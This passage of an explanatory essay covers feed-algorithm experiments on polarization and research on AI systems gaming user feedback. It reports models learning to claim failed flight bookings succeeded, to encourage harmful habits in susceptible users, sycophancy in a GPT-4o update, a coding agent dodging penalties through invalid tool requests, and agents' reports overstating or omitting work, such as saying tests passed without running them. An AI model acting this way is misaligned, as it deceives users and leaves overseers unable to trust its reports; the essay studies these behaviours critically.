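While the algorithm is on, it shows the user posts from accounts they don't follow, and the user starts following five of those accounts. An experiment that switches the algorithm on starts from the first row and doubles the activists' share of the feed. One that switches it off starts from the second row and lowers the share by only two points. If opinions then stay the same, researchers might conclude that the algorithm never mattered, even though it still affects the feed through the accounts it led the user to follow.

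Direct evidence supports part of this explanation. Gauthier and colleagues looked at the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, which show what those people would see if they switched back. These feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. The explanation also fits a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether and political polarization fell, since people who leave also stop seeing posts from the accounts they follow.

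It may also explain why the Meta experiments found no effect. Their participants had already been using the algorithm for some time, and they kept the accounts they followed and the groups they had joined. The experiments by Liu and colleagues could not have detected this effect either, because their website had no accounts to follow.

The explanation is less certain than the effect. The people who started with the chronological feed had chosen it over X's default, the algorithm, and people who make that choice may react differently to what they see. Differences in age, education and the like don't account for the asymmetry, but differences in personality might. Many of these people had presumably used the default feed before, so this was probably not their first exposure to an algorithm. The estimated effect of switching the algorithm on comes from only about 1,200 people and could plausibly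 be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.21. The researchers showed that the followed accounts would remain after the algorithm was switched off, but they couldn't show that the new opinions did, because they never switched the same people on and then off again.

### Hostile posts

Another experiment on X did change affective polarization. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2024) had people install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. The extension detected posts that expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party, and either increased or decreased people's exposure to them.

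This experiment changed how hostile a feed was without changing which side it came from, and the two can vary independently. When Nyhan and colleagues cut like-minded content by a third, uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of what people saw. If hostility is what polarizes people, their experiment barely reduced the cause. The feeds that Milli and colleagues built from people's stated preferences removed much of the other side's content but left in the hostility toward that side.

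Piccardi and colleagues therefore provide good evidence that ranking can affect how people feel about the other party, but much less evidence for Pariser's argument that the problem is the narrow range of what people see.

### What the two camps can still say

The longest of these experiments lasted three months, and many people have used the same platforms for over a decade. Nyhan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't measure what years on Facebook had already done to their participants, though they found no sign that long-time users responded differently from newer ones. To defend short experiments, Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of persuasion experiments in the journal that published theirs. The median exposure was 101 seconds, yet many of these experiments found strong effects. This is a fair answer to the objection that 23 minutes is too short to change any opinion, but it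 doesn't help much with the idea that feeds work through habits that take weeks to form, such as whom people follow.

The camps also disagree about what to measure. Polarization is the distance between groups, and it stays the same if both groups move equally in the same direction. If Democrats go from 30 to 32 on a 100-point scale of conservatism and Republicans go from 70 to 72, the gap is still 40, so a study that measured only the gap would miss the shift. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that party loyalty is also too rigid to change in a few weeks, while opinions about current events are easier to change.

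Sceptics can reply that the effect on X, though real, isn't a filter bubble, which Pariser described as a feed that shows each person their own opinions. The algorithm showed Democrats a larger share of conservative posts than their own choices did. The change in attitudes seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small to be sure. A feed that promotes one side to everyone may still be a serious political problem.

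The Facebook and X results can both be right because the platforms differ. About half the posts Gauthier and colleagues collected on X were political, compared with about 7% of what the median Facebook user saw. The platforms' owners also have different aims and can change their algorithms at any time. *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* reports that TikTok's recommendations to automated accounts leaned Republican. Such accounts have no opinions to change, so this finding concerns only exposure.

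If attitudes follow a bell curve, even an effect of 0.03 standard deviations would move about 1.2% of people from one side of the midpoint to the other, or nearly 2.8 million of Facebook's 231 million monthly US users. That could matter in a close election, but it would still be far too small to support the popular story that recommendations radicalize people en masse, which Liu and colleagues set out to test. They add that they had trouble recruiting enough people for such time-consuming experiments, so researchers may never be able to detect much smaller effects under controlled conditions.

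These experiments also change the feeds of a few thousand people while everyone else's stay the same. If an algorithm rewards angry posts, politicians and publishers may write more of them. The treated and control groups would then both see angrier posts, so comparing the groups would not reveal this effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design holds the supply of videos largely fixed.

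Liu and colleagues argue that the burden of proof has shifted to those who claim that algorithms polarize people. That seems right for the claim that a session of slanted recommendations changes minds. But the experiments so far could hardly have detected slower effects, or effects on a whole society, so it's too early to put the burden of proof for those effects on either side.

### Changed exposure with unchanged attitudes

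Nyhan and colleagues reduced the like-minded share of the feed by a third and found no measurable change in attitudes. This result puts an upper limit on how much a change of that size, over that period, affects the attitudes they measured. It is not evidence against Pariser's first claim, that personalization limits what people see, nor does it show whether the algorithm or the user is more responsible for this.

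It also does not show that the change in exposure was harmless. When Meta removed reshared posts, people saw much less political news and, as CITAP reports, knew less about the news afterwards, even though polarization did not significantly change. Similarly, an agent that leaves something out of a report is more likely to harm readers by depriving them of a fact they needed than by changing their opinions.

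## Systems that learn to change the feedback they receive

Suppose the programmer also rates each morning report with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the developer trains the agent to earn more thumbs-up. The ratings could rise because the agent does better work, for example by restarting the test server so that the three refund tests can run. They could also rise because the programmer's wishes change, for example if months of reports that open with "Payments go through" lead the programmer to stop caring about tests. Or they could rise because the agent leaves the skipped tests out of the report, so the programmer sees no reason to give a thumbs-down. This last case is feedback gaming, which means earning good reactions by influencing or avoiding the feedback instead of doing better work.

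The ratings alone don't show which of these has happened. The agent doesn't need to intend any of them, since training makes it more likely to repeat whatever came before a good reaction.

### Why a longer horizon rewards changing the user

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can raise its score by predicting better or by making its users more predictable. Users become more predictable if their interests change, or if the ones who are hard to predict leave. Krueger and colleagues call an algorithm's changes to its own future data auto-induced distributional shift. Such shift isn't always bad. For example, a system that warns drivers of collisions is meant to prevent crashes, and preventing them changes its future data.

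A recommender gains from changing people only if its reward covers what happens afterwards. Suppose a user sees one video today and one tomorrow, and starts with a 60% chance of clicking on a documentary and a 50% chance of clicking on celebrity gossip. If they see gossip today, their chance of clicking on gossip tomorrow rises to 80%. Seeing a documentary doesn't change their interests.

| Today | Tomorrow | Expected clicks | Expected clicks if tastes had not changed |
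|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | Documentary | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Gossip | Gossip | 0.5 + 0.8 = 1.3 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |

A recommender rewarded only for the next click shows a documentary on both days. One rewarded for the two-day total shows gossip on both days, giving up 0.1 clicks today to gain 0.2 tomorrow. Over ten days, gossip gets 7.7 clicks and documentaries get 6. The last column shows that gossip is worse when the same videos are valued by the tastes the user started with.

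The accurate recommender that Jiang and colleagues simulated also changed people's interests, but only as a by-product of showing them what they already liked. The two-day recommender doesn't show the user what they like best today, because it gets better results tomorrow by changing their interests.

The obvious precaution is to reward only the next click. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if it exists but the learner doesn't act on it, and they tested how reliably short-sighted training hides the incentive to change later feedback. In one test, the learner could give up half a point in any round to get one more point in the next. A short-sighted learner should never make this trade, and ordinary ones almost never did.

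The researchers then added population-based training, a common way to tune learning algorithms. It trains many learners at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that made the sacrifice last round has a higher score now, so it gets copied, even though nobody rewarded it for looking ahead. With large populations, the learners often ended up making the sacrifice. Another standard algorithm, set to ignore the future completely, made the sacrifice 80 to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

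Something similar could happen at a company that runs several versions of its recommender for a month and keeps the one that got the most engagement. The company might select for versions that change their users, even if it trained every version to optimize only for the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy simulation of a news recommender. Showing users an article always increases their interest in that type, and users who like the top article come back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate. The researchers built the change in interests into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that the training method can increase it. Moving learners between copies of the environment, so that none could benefit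 from its own earlier sacrifices, worked in the simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### What the extra engagement costs the user

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, measured the harm, also in a simulation. Their simulated users start with similar tastes and drift toward those they expect the recommender to satisfy. Users with some tastes choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them.

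Carroll and colleagues scored each recommender by the engagement it got, by the value of the items it recommended according to users' initial tastes, and by the value of those items according to the tastes users would have developed if they had seen random recommendations. The tastes developed under random recommendations are a stand-in for how people's tastes would change naturally.

| Recommender | Engagement | Value by initial tastes | Value by "natural" tastes |
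|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term, trained on all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by shifting people's tastes toward content that easily satisfied them. Judged by their original tastes, what it showed them had slightly negative value. Training on all three scores largely fixed this, but engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call that drop slight, though a company that depends on engagement would probably disagree.

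A real platform can't look up its users' tastes as a simulation can, so Carroll and colleagues trained a model to infer tastes from past choices and predict how a new recommender would change them. The model's estimates for the long-term recommender were too high (1.28 by initial tastes, when the true value was −0.08), but it still ranked that recommender below the one trained on all three scores. A platform could run this check before releasing a new recommender.

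It's harder to say which changes are bad. Someone who discovers jazz through a recommender has also moved away from their initial tastes, and this method would count that against the recommender. Carroll and colleagues accept such false alarms for the sake of caution.

Both papers show that the incentive follows from the reward, but not that a real platform has acted on it. Carroll and colleagues chose a set-up in which a long-term learner would act on the incentive, and they note that nobody had yet measured how much recommenders manipulate preferences in practice.

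### From choosing items to writing them

A recommender can only choose from what other people have posted, but a language model writes the text that the user rates, so training can affect every word, including what the model tells the user about its own work. The model also doesn't need a long horizon to benefit from gaming its feedback, because "Your flight is booked" can earn an immediate thumbs-up even if it's false.

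Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained a small, safety-trained model on ratings from users played by other language models.

In one of the four settings, a user asked the model to book something, such as a flight, and the booking tool returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating if the model mentioned it. The model learned to claim that the booking had worked. Sometimes it cast doubt on the trip instead, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in this weather. In the other settings, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in people who wanted encouragement, to leave the risks out of its advice, and to agree with extreme political opinions. These behaviours appeared within a few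 rounds of training.

In the setting that resembled therapy, the researchers then made only some users susceptible, meaning that they would reward the model for encouraging a harmful habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and give everyone else sensible advice, because this strategy earns the most approval. If the susceptible 2% approve only of encouragement and the other 98% only of sensible advice, giving everyone sensible advice wins approval from 98% of users, but a model that can tell the groups apart can win approval from all of them. The gain is only two percentage points, but nothing in the ratings discourages it. The model distinguished the groups using the users' background descriptions, even when these didn't say that anyone was gullible.

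The remedies were disappointing. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking model stopped lying but learned to steer people away from booking, which is harder to detect. Mixing in ordinary safety training improved the model's scores on safety tests but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up 75% of the data. A model that targeted 2% of its users showed nothing unusual on standard tests for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. A test can't trigger the behaviour unless it includes the cues that mark a susceptible user.

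Real users might react differently from language models instructed to give gameable feedback. The 2% is an assumption, not an estimate of how many people are susceptible. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the largest model had 27 billion parameters, which is small by today's standards. The study shows that a simple training method will find and exploit such weaknesses if they exist.

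### Evidence from real people

To support their results, Williams and colleagues cited a study with human evaluators, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). It reported that training on human feedback made a model's answers more convincing but hardly more correct. After this training, evaluators with only a few minutes to check the answers accepted wrong ones more often, by 24.1 percentage points on reading questions and 18.3 on programming.

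That evidence now looks weak. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that major bugs in the code made the training unrealistic and especially easy to game. When they corrected one of the experiments, the effect didn't appear. They don't dispute that human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll also co-wrote the paper by Williams and colleagues, so the criticism doesn't come from an opponent of this line of research.

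Firmer evidence comes from Meta's chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to earn more of the heart emojis that users can attach to a reply. Only about one message in a thousand gets one, so the researchers trained a second model to predict hearts and used its predictions as part of the reward, along with scores for helpfulness and safety. They then tested three versions on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

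| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart when they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to get one. The model therefore learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user says hello and the model replies that it was nice chatting. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

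The goodbyes are clearly gaming, but they may explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. The model also became more cheerful, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship advice and casual chat, where cheerfulness may be part of what people want. The rise is small in absolute terms, at 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, shows that user ratings can miss harm. It looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, for example by confirming a conspiracy theory. These conversations had a higher share of thumbs-up than usual. Ratings were lower than usual when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, but higher than usual when users seemed to have adopted a false belief. People gave bad ratings for harm they had recognized, but people who believe a falsehood don't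 know it is false.

Severe cases were rare, with a severe potential to distort beliefs found in 0.076% of conversations. The potential for any of these harms was much lower in software development than in personal advice. The study can show that thumbs-up ratings would reward conversations with this potential, but not that training on those ratings would make them more common.

### The GPT-4o update

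OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, after adding this kind of feedback to its training. It had released the update on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company changed the model's system prompt on the night of Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day.

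The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as another reward signal. OpenAI believes that this, combined with other changes, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. As with the reply weight in X's formula, changing the weights alone can change which option scores highest, so a flattering answer can outscore a frank one once thumbs ratings count for more of the reward.

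Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data may not have been the main cause. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and initially judged that each change may have contributed. It says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI's checks did not stop the release of a sycophantic model. Before the release, the company gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it based on measures such as thumbs ratings and how much they used it. But if users reward flattery, a flattering model will do well in a trial that relies on their ratings, for the same reason that training produced it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went with the users' reactions.

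In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That should help with flattery that people regret by the next day. But Krueger and Carroll's work suggests that this change also carries a risk, because a model rewarded over months has more to gain from changing what satisfies people.

### A coding agent that learns every five hours

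Cursor, a company that makes programming software, trains its coding agent Composer on the reactions of people using it for their work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours. The company collects users' reactions to the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the model, tests it for regressions and releases it. In a comparison with real users, the trained version's edits stayed in people's code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages.

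Keeping an edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has to go on working with the code. The gains are modest, but they suggest that live reactions can improve an agent's work.

The agent also twice learned to avoid bad feedback. In the first case, Cursor discarded any example in which the agent made an invalid request to a tool, and the agent began making such requests on tasks it was likely to fail. If a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded example 0, then trying a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, so the agent does better by making an invalid request. On a task with an 80% chance of success, trying scores +0.6 on average, so it does better by trying. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid requests as failures.

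In the second case, the agent learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky, because it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is often right, so no single question looked suspicious. But the reward never gave the agent an incentive to stop asking, and its editing rate began to fall steeply. Cursor noticed this through its own monitoring and changed the reward.

Cursor has since added a form of training that doesn't depend on users' reactions. For Composer 2.5, the company inserts a written hint at the step where the agent went wrong and trains the agent toward what it would have done with the hint. Cursor has used this to improve how the agent communicates as well as the code it writes.

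### Would users notice?

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that gaming is a bigger risk in live training but argue that it's also harder to get away with. In a simulation, an agent that cheats just gets a higher score. Real users, who are trying to get something done, are "less forgiving", so each attempt at gaming is in effect a bug report.

This point has some merit, because users can come back the next day to complain that a program doesn't work, which a simulated test suite can't do. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) also supports the idea that users supply information an automatic judge would miss.

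But Cursor's two cases support the argument only weakly. In both, the agent had found behaviour that the reward didn't penalise, so an unforgiving user made no difference to the reward. Cursor discovered that the agent was asking too many questions by tracking how often it edited code, which was recorded separately from the reward. Jackson and colleagues also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That is true by definition, but the dispute is about whether the reward does capture what users want.

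The argument is weakest when users can't see what the agent left out. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analysed this case mathematically. Let *G* be the true value of what an agent did, and let *G*ₒ be the value that a person would expect from the part they can see. The person can be wrong in either direction:

overestimate = max(0, *G*ₒ − *G*)

underestimate = max(0, *G* − *G*ₒ)

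Training on the person's feedback favours whatever makes *G*ₒ highest. If the resulting agent looks better than the best possible agent but is actually worse, the average gap between apparent and actual value, *G*ₒ − *G*, must be larger for it than for the best agent. That gap equals the average overestimate minus the average underestimate, so it can grow only if people overestimate the agent more or underestimate it less. Lang and colleagues prove that at least one of these must occur. They call the first deceptive inflation and the second overjustification, because the agent has given up real value to make its good work visible.

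In the morning report example, suppose a night's work is worth 10 to the programmer if all the tests ran, 4 if three were skipped and the agent reports it, and 0 if three were skipped and the agent doesn't. Tonight the test server is down, so the agent has to skip three tests. If it reports this, the programmer values the work at 4. If it doesn't, and the programmer thinks there is a 10% chance that a report that mentions no skipped tests is hiding some, the programmer values the work at 9. The programmer therefore gives the unreported skips a higher rating, even though the work is then worth 0. The honest report would get the higher rating only if the programmer thought that chance was above 60%.

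Lang and colleagues found the same kind of threshold in a small simulation of an agent that installs software and can suppress error messages. The agent learned to hide the errors once the simulated user's trust reached exactly the level the theory predicted. Distrust can cause a different problem, overjustification. In a second simulation, a user who was too suspicious of silence taught the agent to produce long logs that the user didn't want to read.

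Having many users wouldn't necessarily help either. Suppose one programmer in 50 reads the log, finds that the report left out skipped tests, and gives a −1, while the other 49 give a +1. That report averages 0.96. If an honest report averages 0.5, training will favour the omission. An agent that could tell which programmers read logs would score even higher by disclosing skipped tests only to them. Williams and colleagues found this kind of targeting, though in simulated conversations rather than in reports.

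The timing of feedback makes this worse. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If customers start complaining about refunds three weeks later, the programmer's angry message will probably count against whatever the agent is doing that day. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work longer between reactions, and think feedback will be clearer because users will judge a complete outcome. They seem right about things the programmer can check, such as whether payments go through. But a programmer who doesn't know that the agent skipped the refund tests will judge the outcome as if the tests had passed.

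Lang and colleagues discuss two ways to improve the feedback. The first is to account during training for what people believe about the things they can't see. In their simulations this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases, but they knew exactly what the simulated people believed, which no developer does. The second, more practical way is to combine cheap ratings from people who saw only part of the work with fewer, more expensive ones from people who saw all of it. For the coding agent, that would mean paying someone to read the whole log on some nights and rate the report against it.

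## What agent reports leave out, and agents that learn from user reactions

In the autumn of 2026, several groups of researchers checked coding agents' reports against the agents' logs. These agents did not adapt their reports to a particular reader, so the results show how much a report leaves out before any such learning begins.

### How much of the log reaches the report

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. The agents took 355,942 actions, such as reading a file or running a command.

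The researchers treated the agent's last message in each session as its report. A language model split each report into separate claims. Software then matched each claim to at most one action in the log, and a language model handled the claims that simple text matching couldn't place. Omission is the share of actions that no claim matched:

omission = 1 − (actions matched by a claim ÷ all actions in the log)

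The average was 90.6%, so reports referred to about one action in eleven.

The omission rate is high largely because reports are short. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report contained four claims. Because a claim can match only one action, a report with four claims about 59 actions can't have an omission rate below 93%. Most omissions are harmless, since users don't need a sentence about each of the 30 files an agent opened while looking for the right one. But the rate counts all omissions equally, so two reports can have the same rate even if only one of them mentions that the agent changed a settings file the user had said to leave alone.

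Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also measured what they call recoverability. They gave a language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the log as a list of action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They scored the list with an F1 score, which is 1 if the list matches the log and falls if the list has wrong or missing entries. The average was 0.20. This measure also depends on length. If the model lists four actions, all correct, and the log has 59, the score is 2 × 4 ÷ (4 + 59), or 0.13.

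Another automated measure failed validation. It used a language model to judge whether the log supported the claims that text matching couldn't place. The researchers checked 99 of these claims by hand, without seeing the model's verdicts, and found support for 36%, while the model had found support for 67%. The two agreed on 56% of the claims, only slightly more than expected by chance. The model estimated that 35% of all claims lacked support, but the researchers conclude only that the true figure is probably higher. One agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the text of the test files without running them.

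The omission rate would make a poor warning sign, because it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or deleted the agent's code. Departures from the plan may matter more. The agents dropped about 28% of the steps they had announced. When an agent kept to its plan, its report tended to match the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than the log. A user who reads only the report could miss these departures. The comparison is coarse, because it sorts everything into six types of action, and it doesn't show that these reports were false.

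### Which omissions matter

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured missing information instead of missing actions. An agent worked on 37 real software problems in four stages: investigating, making a fix, testing it and assessing the remaining risk. A language model picked out facts from the full record, including failed attempts and open risks, and wrote questions about them. A model then tried to answer each question, once from the agent's reports alone and once from the full record. Partly correct answers earned half a point.

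| Questions | Score from the reports | Score from the full record | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,799 | 52.0% | 92.7% | 40.7 |
| Final stage of the 30 successful fixes | 57.1% | 91.9% | 34.8 |
| 125 that two models both judged relevant to a supervisor | 55.3% | 91.4% | 36.1 |

Reading everything that had appeared in the agent's terminal window raised the score on all the questions to 73.6%. The agent scored 93.6% when asked directly, so it could have supplied most of the missing information to a user who knew what to ask.

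One question was about which two test scripts an agent had created and what each did, which many users don't need to know. Another agent, working on Django, a framework for building websites, noticed a risk in its own fix. With certain custom user accounts, changing a password could cause a server error on the user's other devices instead of a normal logout. Anyone running such a website would want to know this, but the agent's progress reports didn't convey it.

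The last row of the table is meant to separate these two kinds of omission. The gap is nearly as large for relevant questions as for all questions, which suggests that agents do little to favour what a supervisor needs. But the two models rated about two thirds of the questions relevant, which is a generous standard, and no human supervisors took part.

A fact is also consequential if learning it changes what the supervisor does. Xu and colleagues tested this with a language model playing the supervisor. Adding a fact that the reports had failed to convey changed its next instruction 19 percentage points more often than adding one it could already have known. There was less evidence that the new instructions used the added fact.

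Two people examined 195 facts that a reader couldn't recover from the reports. They estimated that the agent had mentioned 55 to 59% of such facts in too little detail and left out 34 to 42% entirely. In the morning report, "some tests did not run" would be a mention, but the programmer couldn't tell from it that the gap concerns refunds. Adding a bare mention to the reports made no detectable difference to the scores. Scores were 19 points higher with supporting evidence than with a bare mention, but the researchers could see the answers when they chose that evidence.

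Agents could also tell their users more without writing longer reports. When a language model with access to the full record rewrote the reports at about the same length, scores rose by about eight points.

### Claims that the log contradicts

A false claim can do more harm than an omission, because it gives the reader a reason not to look further. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 12 models on five review tasks, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a set of mathematical proofs. Each model could process all the files for a task at once, and the researchers asked each agent to report how it had scoped its review.

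A file counted as read if the agent saw even one line found in no other file. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. The researchers had also planted defects in the files, so they could check what the incomplete reviews missed:

| What the agent reported after an incomplete review | Share of incomplete reviews | Planted defects missed |
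|---|---|---|
| Claimed to have read everything | 52.8% | 58.2% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 27.5% | 42.0% |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% | 76.8% |

Smyth and colleagues call the reviews in the first two rows misleading, and these make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews. Agents that had read at least part of every file missed 32.4% of the defects, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed about 1.8 times that share.

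The agents that admitted a gap missed the most defects. Agents often admitted gaps in the proof-checking task, where defects were hard to spot, which explains part of the difference. Still, their users knew that the review was incomplete and could ask for the rest. A user who judged the reports by how finished they sounded would have preferred the misleading ones.

These percentages don't describe agents' work in general. The researchers made the tasks demanding partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, and they developed the tasks mainly by testing Anthropic's Claude Opus. Delegation doesn't seem to solve the problem. In a separate experiment with six models, requiring the agent to hand parts of the review to helper agents led to more complete reviews. But of the reviews that were still incomplete, 83 to 100% were misleading, depending on the model.

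Reports from everyday work contain fewer problems, though still many. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 435 reports from the same public collection of sessions that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used. Of these, 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's own records contradicted or didn't support, and 57 contained three or more.

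To find out what kinds of claims go wrong, Yang and colleagues also collected 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong or unsupported. The categories overlap slightly:

| Kind of problem | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% |
| Misreported observations, such as a wrong count | 13.3% |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% |
| Work or evidence credited to the wrong place or version | 8.3% |

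Some of these are minor, as when one agent reported that a list of pending tasks had grown from 6 to 14, when it had grown to 10. Others leave the job undone. One agent combined two sets of code changes, passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but it had sent the result to the wrong copy of the project, so the change the user was waiting for never arrived.

The user noticed the problem in that case because the original page still showed conflicts. The collection includes only problems that users noticed, so it probably underrepresents claims that are hard for a reader to check. On average, sorting out a challenged claim took 4.3 more user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time, although half the cases took less than six minutes.

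Software can catch many of these claims if it has the agent's log. Yang and colleagues built a detector that compares each claim in a report with the log. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were in fact unfaithful. The language model used in the detector caught only 60% when the researchers just asked it to find unfaithful claims.

### How people read reports and logs

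Few users do this checking themselves. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who used spot checks and rules of thumb instead of fully reviewing their agents' work. They also cite a study of four software engineers whose attention declined as a task went on.

In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents. Most looked at what the agent had done only after it finished, while others followed intermediate steps when a task was ambiguous or risky. The users doubted agents' own summaries and wanted evidence of the actions behind them.

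The researchers then built VibeTrace, which displays the log as a diagram of connected steps, and watched eight experienced users work with it. The users typically started from the conversation with the agent, used an overview to find the relevant part of the run, and opened the details there. They didn't follow the whole run. They differed in how much they wanted to check, and some cared mainly about the result.

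One of the eight had asked an agent to compare two techniques and present the findings as a web page. He saw three errors marked in red and opened them one by one. He then looked for the cause in the summary at the end of the run instead of reading the steps in between. The agent had done the research but couldn't produce the page because it lacked permission to write files. Red marks help users find steps that failed, but they don't show tests that the agent never tried to run.

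In a separate test, Yan and colleagues gave 20 people multiple-choice questions about excerpts from ten agent runs. With VibeTrace, people answered 95% correctly and took 44 seconds per question, compared with 76% and 100 seconds using an ordinary log. A good display helps people answer questions they are given, but the test doesn't show whether they would have thought to ask those questions themselves. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also mention an interface designed to help people find an agent's errors, which raised users' confidence more than their accuracy.

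This way of reading affects what an agent can learn from which details users open. If users open the details that an overview leads them to, how often they open each one depends partly on what the agent put in the overview.

### Learning when to offer help

Some agents already learn from their users' reactions, though usually to decide something other than what goes into a report. Coco, the desktop assistant that Shao and colleagues built, learns when to offer help. It watches the screen, keeps notes on what the user is doing and decides every so often whether to make a suggestion. It treats a decision to make one as correct if the user engages with the suggestion and as wrong if the user rejects it. In the researchers' trial with real users, dismissing a suggestion without opening it counted as a rejection.

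Shao and colleagues warn that an assistant relying only on these signals could learn to intervene less often. It would then get fewer reactions and learn less. An agent is caught in the same missing-data loop after it drops part of its report. Coco therefore also reviews times when it stayed silent. If the user then got stuck, kept repeating the same operation or asked an AI for help, Coco counts its silence as a mistake.

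The researchers acknowledge that this search finds possible opportunities without confirming that users want them. Someone may repeat an operation because they enjoy doing it by hand. The search also depends on visible signs of need, and a programmer who doesn't know that the refund tests were skipped won't show any.

To test the learning on a larger scale, Shao and colleagues had a language model play four kinds of users, from one who wanted as much automation as possible to one who wanted help only when stuck. With one of the models they tried, Coco made 49% of the wanted interventions after learning, up from 17%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 5% to 25%. After learning, Coco still did better overall than the same model given a full description of the simulated user. They also tested versions without Coco's notes on earlier activity or without its written observations, but these comparisons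 don't show how much the search for missed opportunities contributed.

Ten people then used Coco for a week in their everyday work, and its average F1 score rose from 0.20 to 0.52. On the first day, six of the ten received no suggestions they rated as helpful, but all six did later.

The F1 score counts a suggestion the user liked as a hit, a rejected one as a false alarm, and a direct request for help while Coco was silent as a miss. On a day with four of each, the score is 2 × 4 ÷ (2 × 4 + 4 + 4), or 0.5. If the user stops asking Coco for help and nothing else changes, the score rises to 8 ÷ 12, or 0.67. Shao and colleagues note that people may want help without asking for it, so the count of misses may be too low. The study also had no comparison group using a version that didn't learn, so some of the improvement may have come from people getting used to Coco.

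### Daily cards and research reports

ChatGPT Pulse looked more like the programmer's morning report. It did research overnight and presented the results the next day as cards that the user could scan or open for more detail. OpenAI launched it for Pro subscribers in September 2025. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), users could rate cards with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, request topics for the next day, and view or delete their past feedback. Students who tried it early often found it useful only once they told it what they wanted to see. A card disappeared after a day unless the user saved it or asked a follow-up question.

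OpenAI's *ChatGPT Pulse*, the help page that announced the service's retirement in 2026, lists the signals Pulse used to suggest topics, which include direct requests, past chats, connected apps and "card interactions" such as thumbs ratings. OpenAI describes the aim as balancing personalization with discovery. The page doesn't specify whether opening a card counted as an interaction, so Pulse is not evidence of a system that learned from which cards users opened.

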